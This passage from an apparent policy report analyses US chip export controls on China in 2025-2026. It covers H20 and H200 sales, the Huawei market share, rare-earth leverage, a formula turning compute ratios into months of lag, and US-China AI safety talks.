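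Progress can accelerate if the ratio is above 1, because each doubling of effort then more than doubles the supply of automated research. Tadepalli's central estimates of the two growth rates, in logarithmic units, are 0.92 and 0.86 a year. The resulting ratio is 1.07, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability. The largest source of uncertainty is the rate of efficiency gains, for which published estimates vary widely.

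The calculation also leaves out the compute needed to run experiments and train new models. That need could slow everyone down, but it would slow a country with few chips the most. The difficulty of dividing research among millions of AI workers and combining the results could also limit acceleration, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The same page reports a modest sign of faster work at OpenAI. The share of working days on which contributors to its Codex program completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 8 percent a year later.

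In April 2026 Epoch said the gains from using AI in research were perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. If it does, the country with more chips could also pull further ahead in methods, even if the ratio of chips between the two countries stayed the same.

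## Does using a chokepoint weaken it?

Refusing to sell a product gives the buyer a reason to make it, so a chokepoint tends to weaken with use. How quickly it weakens depends on how hard the product is to make. American controls have quickly pushed Chinese buyers toward Chinese AI chips, but Chinese factories still can't make enough of them, partly because other American controls limit the factories' access to equipment and memory.

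### How denial creates a competitor

Cutting off a product first raises its price. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At that price, buyers will consider a Chinese chip they once thought too slow or too hard to program.

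High prices also help chip designers recover their development costs. Suppose a Chinese company makes a chip for 40,000 yuan and needs 4 billion yuan to develop the next one. If competition from imports holds the price at 50,000 yuan, it has to sell 400,000 chips to raise the money. If imports stop and the price rises to 80,000 yuan, it has to sell only 100,000. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) counts the protected home market among China's structural advantages because reliable demand lets firms cut costs, pay for research and justify larger investments.

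Finally, cutting off China's access to chips makes self-reliance a security goal. A Chinese company that buys from Huawei gets a slower chip but also a supplier that Washington can't order to stop selling. Beijing may think Huawei's chips are worth subsidising even if they never make a profit.

Companies can also redesign their products to avoid controlled parts, which Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* calls "designing out". Huawei replaced chips from the American company Qualcomm in its Mate 60 Pro phone, and Qualcomm lost sales of 60 million chipsets in 2024 as a result. Companies outside China may do the same. CEPA's *Export Controls* reports complaints from trade associations that American rules on foreign-made goods give European firms a reason to avoid American technology.

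These incentives weaken a chokepoint only if someone can make a substitute. The ban on Nvidia's best chips sends customers to Huawei, but the bans on EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory limit how many chips Huawei can sell them. Huawei can spend its higher profits on research into Chinese lithography, but it can't buy an EUV machine from ASML.

Threatening to use a chokepoint can give a seller more influence than using it, because a buyer who still relies on the product has something to lose. But the threat works only if the buyer believes it, and a buyer who believes it will start looking for alternatives. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even adding conditions to sales can shorten how long American firms have influence over Chinese AI. A permanent ban gives up the threat, since the seller has nothing left to withhold.

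### How the Cold War controls weakened

From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted exports of military and dual-use technology to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares CoCom with today's controls on China, the Soviets got much of the technology anyway. By the early 1980s, about 1,000 KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

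CoCom's members weakened it too. During the 1970s they requested thousands of exceptions a year. Toshiba of Japan at first refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. The Soviets used Toshiba's machines to make quieter submarine propellers.

The controls probably still slowed the Soviets down. In 1978, the official who had directed the Defense Department's export controls estimated that they contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics, though he was judging his own program. The Soviet economy was a bigger obstacle. Factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to try new methods. By the time engineers had copied a Western plant, Western technology had advanced.

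CoCom is good evidence that export controls leak. But four decades of denial did not produce a competitive Soviet chip industry, so it is weak evidence that controls create a rival industry. China is much better than the Soviet Union was at using the technology it obtains. After the United States cut Huawei off from advanced chips, the company built its 5G base stations with older 28-nanometer chips. By 2023 it was selling a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made in China.

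### Withhold chips or sell them?

Two American policies aim for a lasting lead. One withholds chips to limit how much AI China can train and run. The other sells China somewhat older chips, so that Chinese developers keep using American technology and their money helps fund American firms. According to CEPA's *US Chips and China*, the White House thinks it can shape China's technological rise but not stop it, while Congress still considers denial feasible.

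McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei's small output shows the controls are working, and that selling chips to China would give away the advantage. He calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. If four large Chinese companies divided those chips equally, each could build a data center almost three times as powerful as the largest one operating in late 2025.

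Supporters of sales reply that older chips can win American companies customers without giving up the lead. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended H20 sales by calling the chip Nvidia's "fourth-best". But American chips have improved so much faster than Chinese ones that even an old model can be better than anything China makes. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) therefore proposes selling only chips that match those China already makes in quantity, and capping sales to keep an American lead in total compute of about 8 or 9 to 1. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, would stop sales whenever the lead fell below 10 to 1. Either rule would be hard to apply because nobody knows the present ratio exactly. AI Frontiers estimates that it is between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, so it isn't clear whether Moolenaar's rule would allow any sales.

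Those who favor selling chips to China also argue that lost sales mean less money for research. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, estimates that American firms would lose about $77 billion in chip sales in the first year of a complete break with China. In her model, mainland Chinese firms gain only $9 billion, while South Korean firms gain $21 billion and European Union firms $15 billion. Such a break would hurt American companies but do little to build up Chinese ones. The model covers the whole chip trade, so it's a weak guide to the effects on AI chips alone.

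*Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) describes the controls as a tax on the companies that produce the American lead. During the Cold War, the federal government could risk angering technology companies because it paid for so much of their work. It funded 65 percent of American research and development in 1960, but only 19 percent in 2024. Companies now lobby against the controls, and policy swings between strict and lax, so China can stockpile equipment during the lax periods.

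One objection is that chip factories are already full, so Nvidia can sell other buyers the chips it doesn't sell to China. Bloomfield and Gordon accept that lost sales may not reduce output in the short run, but they expect a smaller market to discourage long-term investment. They propose combining stricter controls with tax credits for the affected industries. Their proposal weakens the revenue argument for selling chips to China, because the US government could support American research without giving China more compute.

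Both sides disagree about how much denial would speed up Chinese production. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates the ratio of compute in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms in 2030 under two policies:

| American policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
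| Enforce limits on smuggling and rental, and end H200 sales | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

On these estimates, strict enforcement gives the larger lead by 2030 whether Chinese production grows quickly or slowly. Even if enforcement guaranteed fast Chinese growth and the more open policy guaranteed slow growth, both policies would leave the same ratio of 5 to 1. The open policy might produce a larger lead later if denial permanently sped up Chinese chipmaking. Renting chips suits a strategy of dependence better than selling them, because a cloud company can still cut off a customer.

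### What happened to the H20 and H200

The Trump administration banned sales of the H20 to China in April 2025. By August it had reversed the ban, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called renewed sales "a strategic misstep" in a letter to Lutnick quoted in Phenomenal World (2025).

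Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. McGuire thought this was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. On 8 December 2025, the administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. But Beijing restricted imports of the H200 too, so bargaining can't be the whole explanation.

The Commerce Department's rule of 13 January 2026 required exporters to certify that their sales would not materially delay American orders, and it capped total shipments to China at half of comparable shipments to American users. The chips had to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, where they incurred a 25 percent tariff. AI Frontiers calculated that the rule could allow as many as 2 million sales, while researchers cited by the Institute for Security and Technology estimated just under 1 million.

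Far fewer chips reached mainland China. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that the US had approved ten Chinese buyers by May, but deliveries were still negligible in mid-July. That month, Chinese officials reportedly told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prioritize Chinese chips for inference. The first deliveries came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its US allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

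By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and smaller numbers had entered China through intermediaries. Even if all ten approved buyers had received that many, the total would be 100,000, at most about a tenth of what the American rule could have allowed. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

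Those sales are hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s that Reuters' unnamed sources said were in Hong Kong. If all of them had sold for $2.4 billion, each would have cost $4,000, about a tenth of the per-chip price of servers offered in mainland China a year earlier. The stockpile may be smaller than the sources believed, or Nvidia may not have recorded most of the chips as licensed sales.

The record weakens the argument for selling chips to China, because sales can't keep China dependent on American chips if Beijing won't let them in. Chinese companies still want the chips. They had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by April 2026, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent later ordered over 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow. Beijing has managed this demand, in some cases by reportedly making companies buy Chinese chips alongside foreign ones in a "70:30"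 ratio. The Institute for Security and Technology expected the H200 to fill the gap temporarily while Chinese production grew.

The case for withholding chips hasn't been cleanly tested either. Chinese compute stayed scarce in 2026 partly because Beijing limited imports that Washington had approved, so the effect of selling a million H200s remains unknown. Beijing's limits contributed to the scarcity that supporters of withholding wanted, but also gave Huawei a protected market, which supporters of selling had feared.

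### A larger share of a constrained market

Chinese chipmakers are replacing Nvidia in China. In June 2026, the research firm TrendForce forecast that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market would fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026 (Deng 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). It expected Chinese chip companies' share to rise from 46 to 56 percent, and the share of chips that Chinese internet firms designed for themselves to rise from 20 to 23 percent.

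Other counts give different numbers. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a later TrendForce forecast of 90 percent for Chinese suppliers. It also cites estimates from the investment firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share fell from 66 percent in 2024 to 40 percent in 2025 and would reach 8 percent in 2026. Another count put Nvidia's 2025 share higher, at 55 percent of the 4 million AI chips sold in China. These sources probably define the market differently and may treat smuggled chips differently, but they agree that Nvidia is losing share to Chinese suppliers.

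A supplier's share can rise because it sells more chips or because its competitors sell fewer. Chinese suppliers sold about 1.6 million chips in 2025, by the count that puts the total market at 4 million. TrendForce expects Chinese shipments of high-end AI chips to grow by more than 83 percent in 2026. If that rate applied to all 1.6 million, Chinese suppliers would sell about 3 million. That would be 90 percent of the market only if the market shrank to about 3.3 million chips.

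This calculation mixes figures that may not cover the same products, so the fall in total sales is uncertain. But it shows how Chinese suppliers could take nearly all of their home market while their customers had fewer chips than before. The average Chinese chip is slower than Nvidia's best, so computing power could fall by more than the number of chips. The tripling of H200 server prices is better evidence about supply than any market share, because buyers with plenty of good alternatives wouldn't pay so much for a chip released in 2024.

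### What the 2022 controls did and didn't cause

China wanted its own chip industry well before October 2022. In 2014 it set up a national fund to invest in chips, and its Made in China 2025 plan made them a priority the following year. Chinese companies also came to dominate solar panels and lithium-ion batteries without first losing access to American products. The Chinese government would probably have supported Chinese AI chips even if the US had never restricted Nvidia's sales to China.

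Earlier American controls still contributed to that support. The United States stopped the telecoms company ZTE from buying American products in 2018 and tightened its restrictions on Huawei in 2020. A Chinese policy that began in 2021 may therefore be a response to American controls, even though it came before the controls on AI chips.

The 2022 controls probably changed the behavior of Chinese companies more than the aims of their government. Alibaba and ByteDance could buy the best American chips before then, so they had little reason to put up with Huawei's software until their supply was at risk. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* says Huawei executives openly credit American policy with helping to transform the company, though they have an interest in portraying sanctions as a failure.

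Beijing's limits on the H200 show that looser American controls don't end China's push for self-reliance. The controls may still have affected that push, because Washington had banned and then allowed the H20 within about four months, giving Chinese officials good reason to expect another reversal.

Controls on equipment and memory have held back the industry that the chip controls encouraged. Nobody has measured the net effect. Huawei's output is so small next to Nvidia's that the limits on supply have probably outweighed the boost to demand so far. That could change if Chinese companies use the extra revenue to develop good lithography machines and memory.

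### Rare earths and mutual exposure

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, metals used in products such as powerful magnets and chipmaking equipment. It has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make chips, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Some foreign carmakers soon ran short of magnets and had to stop production.

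In October, China announced controls on five more rare earths. It also claimed authority over foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the United States claims authority over foreign-made chips.

China appears to have won concessions with these controls. The reported exchange in the summer of 2025 restored sales of American chip-design software and the H20. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, at the end of October, Beijing suspended its newest controls for a year, and Washington did the same with a rule that had extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. The H200 decision followed in December, but it's harder to credit to the rare-earth controls because Nvidia had also lobbied for it for months.

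Beijing got these results by restricting supply and then offering to restore it, an offer that a policy of permanent denial rules out. But its chokepoint can also weaken, because high prices and the fear of another cutoff give other countries a reason to build their own mines and refineries.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what industries buy from one another, and modeled a shock to Taiwan's supply and a break in trade. The estimate suggests that China would suffer more than the United States from a general loss of foreign chips, which gives Beijing a strong reason to keep pursuing self-reliance. The estimate doesn't measure the damage China could do by withholding minerals.

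The United States is exposed in other ways. Ruberry reports that more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy comes from China. Losing even a small share can stop a factory if it includes a material with no ready substitute. The USCC, a commission that advises Congress, also warns in *Chained to China* (2025) that the United States may soon depend on China for older types of chips found in a wide range of electronics.

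China can deter American controls by threatening losses that Washington is unwilling to accept, even if China is the more exposed country. Rhodium Group thinks fear of such retaliation will help keep Washington from committing fully to either strict enforcement or open trade.

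## How long does a lead in computing power last?

If one country has ten times as much computing power as another, the follower would probably take about a year to reach the leader's present level of AI. So far, Chinese models have trailed by less than a year. The leader's advantage in how much AI it can run could last much longer, because better methods let both countries run more.

### Turning a ratio into months

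Smuggling, rental, domestic chips and shared methods all affect the follower's effective compute, so one calculation can combine them. Suppose the leader has R times as much effective compute as the follower. Each year the follower's stock of chips grows by a factor of h and its efficiency by a factor of a. The time it needs to reach the leader's present level is:

years = ln R ÷ ln(h × a)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI found that the computing power of chips sold worldwide has recently grown by a factor of 2.5 a year. Using that figure for h assumes that China's stock keeps pace with the world market. A value of 3 for a is at the cautious end of the plausible range for a follower. With these values, a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's effective compute reaches three quarters of the leader's present amount after a year and all of it after about 14 months.

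| Leader's advantage | If the follower's chips grow 2.5-fold a year | If they grow 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 1 | 19 months | 26 months |
| 10 to 1 | 14 months | 18 months |
| 5 to 1 | 10 months | 13 months |
| 3 to 1 | 7 months | 9 months |

This is an illustration, not a published forecast. It assumes that growth rates stay constant, that both countries start with equally good methods and put the same share of their compute into their best models, and that the follower's progress doesn't depend on the leader's. The growth rate of chip sales may not stay constant, since Epoch AI puts it at roughly sixfold in 2023 and sees some signs, though not statistically significant ones, that it is still slowing.

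The formula doesn't give the date when a lead ends, because the leader's compute keeps growing too. If both countries' effective compute grows at the same rate, a follower that is 14 months behind stays 14 months behind. If the leader's computing power from chips grows 2.5-fold a year and the follower's grows 1.5-fold, a tenfold advantage becomes 17-fold after a year, and the lag rises from 18 months to 22.

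### Which leak matters most

Changing one input at a time shows how much each leak matters. The starting values are a ratio of 10, an h of 2.5 and an a of 3, which give a lead of 14 months.

| Input | Range | Time to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of effective compute (R) | 25 down to 5 | 19 down to 10 months |
| Yearly growth in chips (h) | 1.5 up to 5 | 18 down to 10 months |
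| Yearly growth in efficiency (a) | 1.6 up to 10 | 20 down to 9 months |

Smuggling and rental cut R by about half, based on ChinaTalk's figures. At these growth rates, halving R always shortens the lag by about four months, whether R falls from 10 to 5 or from 50 to 25. Errors in counting chips have a limited effect on the lag for the same reason. The whole plausible range for the American advantage, 5:1 to 15:1, gives a lag of 10 to 16 months.

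American export policy can change the ratio of American to Chinese computing power more than smuggling does. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, Adamson, Khan and colleagues estimated that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if no chips were exported or smuggled to China. Approving sales of the B30A, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, would cut that ratio to less than 4. These ratios correspond to Chinese lags of about 20 and 8 months. But they cover only the chips added in one year, so the ratio of total stocks would change more slowly.

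Domestic chips raise h. If Chinese companies make about 1.1 million H100e in 2026 and China can already use 2.8 million, its total would grow 1.4-fold even if it got no other new chips. A follower at a tenfold disadvantage would then need 19 months, compared with 25 with no new chips. The highest value of h in the table, 5, is the yearly growth in training compute for frontier language models since 2020, according to Epoch AI. China could reach that rate for a while by moving chips from other work into training.

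Shared methods have the most effect on how long the lead lasts. Without any improvement in efficiency, the follower would need 30 months instead of 14, even if its stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year. Shared methods are also the input that researchers know least about and that chip controls affect least.

### Other estimates of the same lag

Scott Alexander gives a similar conversion in the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, or half to one generation of models, where one generation is the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The one-year figure is close to the formula's result. A two-year lag would mean China's effective compute grows only about 3.2-fold a year. If chips alone provide 2.5-fold growth, better methods would add little, yet Alexander thinks most advances spread quickly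 between the two countries.

The AI Futures Project expects a much shorter lag, with China only three to six months behind through 2028, even though it estimates that the United States has five times China's compute. In its scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 and puts 10 percent of the world's AI compute into one national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. That company then has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, and the formula gives a lag of two to four months for that ratio. The forecast therefore depends heavily on pooling. DeepSeek and Moonshot were still releasing rival models in 2026, so China doesn't appear to have pooled its chips to that extent.

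Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is the most optimistic about the American lead. It argues that stricter chip controls and action against distillation might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that such policies would hold back. With an h of 2.5 and an a of 3, a 12-month lead requires a compute advantage of 7.5 to 1, and a 24-month lead requires 56 to 1. If the controls also cut China's chip growth to 1.5-fold a year, a 24-month lead would still require 20 to 1. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China, which gives a lead of 14 to 19 months, depending on which growth rate is used. Chips alone could plausibly produce a lead in the lower half of Anthropic's range, but the upper half would also require China to lose much of its access to American methods.

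### Why Chinese models trail by less

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In the formula, a seven-month gap corresponds to a ratio of about 3 to 1, well below the actual ratio of chips.

One possible reason is that China concentrates its compute on a few training runs, but estimates for individual models give this only limited support. According to Epoch AI, Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. OpenAI used about 16 times as many, 6.6 × 10^25, for GPT-5, released three months earlier, though Epoch calls that figure speculative. Yet Kimi scored 145 on Epoch's capabilities index, only five points below GPT-5. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is about four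 months of progress. Moonshot seems to have used its compute much more efficiently, at least as measured by tests.

Distillation could explain a good part of that. If it lets a follower use a third as much compute, a tenfold disadvantage becomes in effect a 3.3-fold one, and the lag falls from 14 months to seven. A threefold saving fits the little evidence there is, but so would a somewhat larger or smaller one. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts say this isn't the only explanation.

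If distillation matters this much, the follower's speed depends partly on the leader's. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the capabilities China develops itself from those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and researchers' use of American models. They would rather ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. A seven-month lag wouldn't necessarily close after a seven-month pause, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American advances to learn from.

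Tests may also miss part of the gap. The blogger scaling01 estimated in July 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, which gives 58 percent of its weight to AI agents and short programming tasks. On Epoch's broader index, it was about 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Both figures measure how long ago American models were at Kimi K3's score, while the formula gives the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. scaling01's central forecasts were that Chinese models would take 8.6 to 11 months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which selected partners had received in April. That is close to the formula's result for an advantage of 5 to 1.

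The same analysis gives reasons to think that even these figures are too low. Test scores don't reflect a model's size or how expensive it is to run, American companies hold back some of their strongest models, and their longer safety testing may delay releases by about a month. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Seven to 11 months is probably a better estimate of the lead in time than either the historical average or the formula alone.

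### Ten times as many AI workers

Lennart Heim, who co-wrote some of the main research on controlling compute, thinks it is a mistake to focus on model scores. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes this argument by comparing compute to factory equipment. A company with fewer production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make as many or try as many new ones. Likewise, China can give one developer enough chips for a competitive model, but that leaves fewer for experiments, other developers, and users at home and abroad.

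Heim compares AI systems to remote employees. With roughly ten times China's compute, the United States could put ten times as many of them to work on drug discovery, logistics or AI research, even if both countries had equally good models. He expected Chinese models to catch up during 2025, though his argument doesn't depend on it. They had not quite caught up on Epoch's index, where DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 145 that December and GPT-5.2 scored 152.

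A lead in quantity should last longer than a lead in time because shared methods leave the ratio between the two countries unchanged. For China to erase a tenfold advantage in five years, its chip stock would have to grow each year by a factor about 1.6 times America's. If America's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, China's would have to grow fourfold. The forecasts for Huawei make that very unlikely, and the United States stays ahead in 2030 in all of Rhodium Group's scenarios, by a ratio of between 3 to 1 and 17 to 1.

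The United States can probably hold a lead in the quantity of computing power until at least 2030, but it's less clear how much richer or safer that will make it. Heim told TIME that the United States leads on most measures, but that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have." Ten copies of a model that can't find a flaw in a well-defended network may do no better than one. The value of the lead also depends on how the United States uses its chips. Alexander describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models that are one or two years behind while putting them into factories, drones and missile targeting sooner.

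### Could a short lead grow?

Anthropic argues that a "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", because more chips allow more experiments and more automated research. Suppose automated research raises the leader's yearly gain in efficiency from threefold to sixfold while the follower stays at threefold. After a year, a tenfold advantage in effective compute becomes twentyfold, and the follower's lag grows from 14 months to 18.

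The result reverses if the new methods leak. A follower whose efficiency also grows sixfold a year reaches the leader's present level in only 10 months. More AI researchers therefore lengthen the lead only if the leader can keep their discoveries from spreading, which American companies haven't managed to do for long.

But a shorter lag can matter more if AI is improving faster. The AI Futures Project modeled what would happen if AI multiplied the supply of research talent by 1,000, with each AI researcher as productive as the best humans. It found that progress would be only 25 times faster, because researchers would still need compute to test their ideas. At that speed, six months would bring as much progress as 12.5 years at the old pace. A country that automated research six months before its rival might get a decisive advantage from a lead that looks trivial today.

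There are some signs that a lead of a given number of months now means a larger gap in capability. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and by eight points on its index. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, eight points would take about seven months. In November, the record on the index reached 174, which was 13 points above scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview seven months earlier. Larger models could explain much of this faster progress, even without automated research.

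Direct evidence from the companies is weaker. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (Lambert, 2026), Epoch AI's JS Denain says the most striking figure OpenAI has published is that its researchers' spending on the programming tool Codex doubled every month. He takes this as a sign that they find the tool valuable, but doesn't think the companies' published data are strong evidence of imminent, self-sustaining acceleration. According to Epoch AI, the head of Z.ai, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. On present evidence, the United States can hold a lead of somewhat less than a year if it keeps its advantage in chips. A government that counts on this lead growing is betting on both automated research and much better secrecy.

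### Keeping a capability out of reach

Lasting denial is the least realistic of the three aims. Even if China never got another chip, it could make up for a tenfold gap in computing power through better methods alone in about two years, or about five if the efficiency of its methods grew only 1.6-fold a year. No plausible export control would cut off its supply completely, since China already makes some chips of its own.

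Chip controls can keep a capability from China for longer if it needs an enormous number of chips working at once, as running a million AI researchers might. China could have a good enough model and still lack the chips to run a million copies of it. The capability would stay out of reach no longer than the United States kept its lead in number of chips.

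## Has the belief in a lasting lead made a US-China agreement harder?

The belief that the United States can keep its AI lead has probably made an agreement to limit AI development harder to reach, but it hasn't stopped the two governments from talking. During 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI safety, to set up a channel for AI incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of these steps would reduce the US lead. American officials cite the lead when they argue against stronger limits, though some would probably oppose those limits anyway.

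### What would count as evidence

If belief in a lasting lead is an obstacle to an agreement, the record should show American officials refusing limits on AI, or attaching conditions to them, because of the gap with China. It should also show Chinese officials asking for looser chip controls in return for an agreement, and both governments becoming more or less willing to negotiate as their view of the gap changes.

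Public statements are imperfect evidence of whether belief in a lasting lead has made an agreement harder. A president who dislikes regulation can cite China because voters find that argument persuasive, and a Chinese spokesperson can attack chip controls without expecting to negotiate over them. The most informative cases are those in which a government accepts one proposal and rejects another that differs mainly in how it would affect the lead.

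### Three summits in 2026

The Biden administration held one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Diplomacy on AI safety made little progress in 2025. In July China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and said the short supply of AI chips was a problem for AI development. In September a White House adviser told the United Nations that the United States rejected centralised global governance of AI. When Trump met Xi in South Korea at the end of October, their truce covered tariffs, rare earths and export blacklists, but not AI safety.

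The two presidents agreed to start new AI safety talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials think the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. By that reasoning, even a government that cares only about its lead would gain something from the talks.

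Chinese officials said in July that they were ready to carry out what the leaders had agreed, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026). The first dialogue on AI took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This put AI safety in the same process as tariffs, which could make it easier to trade a concession on one for a concession on the other.

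Trump expected little from Xi's visit to Washington later that month. He said AI would be a big topic, but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same way, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The governments still scheduled an AI dialogue for November and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs. Three days later, a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing was willing to continue the government dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

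The leaders met for the third time that year on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on AI safety but gives no details of the guardrails.

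### How officials talk about the lead

Trump has cited the American lead as a reason to oppose limits on AI. When a reporter asked him on 13 September whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

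Trump sounded more flexible in November. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he told CBS he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States in "a deep second position" to China. He also said that China didn't restrict AI in this way. That isn't quite accurate. China has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023, though its rules deal largely with content.

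Ten days later in Shenzhen, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He warned that robust regulation would "stifle" the industry, Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports. If his only worry were that regulation would bind American companies alone, he should prefer a treaty to a domestic law, because a treaty would bind China too. His objection therefore seems to include a dislike of regulation itself as well as a fear of falling behind.

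The lead affects some agreements and not others, because an official who believes it will last can easily accept a promise that leaves it intact. Bessent's comments after Shenzhen are the best example. He said that American AI companies needed to stay ahead and that China was probably many years behind in building its own chips, but that the competition would not affect the agreement on military AI.

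The evidence that China has made access to chips a condition of an agreement is weaker. On 30 August a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV set terms for "substantive" talks. Washington had to prove that American AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The post also called for the two countries to distinguish jointly between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition". This was probably partly a complaint about chip controls, which Washington justifies on security grounds, but the post did not demand an end to them. The first AI dialogue went ahead within weeks, although Congress had passed no such rules for American companies.

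A better test came on 16 November, when the Commerce Department issued its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies on the day Trump left for Asia. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of abusing export controls, and Beijing said it would take any necessary countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Two days later, Xi met Trump as planned. The new chip controls did not prevent a modest understanding on AI, though they might still prevent a more demanding one.

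The wish for good relations with China may also have delayed chip controls. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on chip exports to avoid a "blow up" with China.

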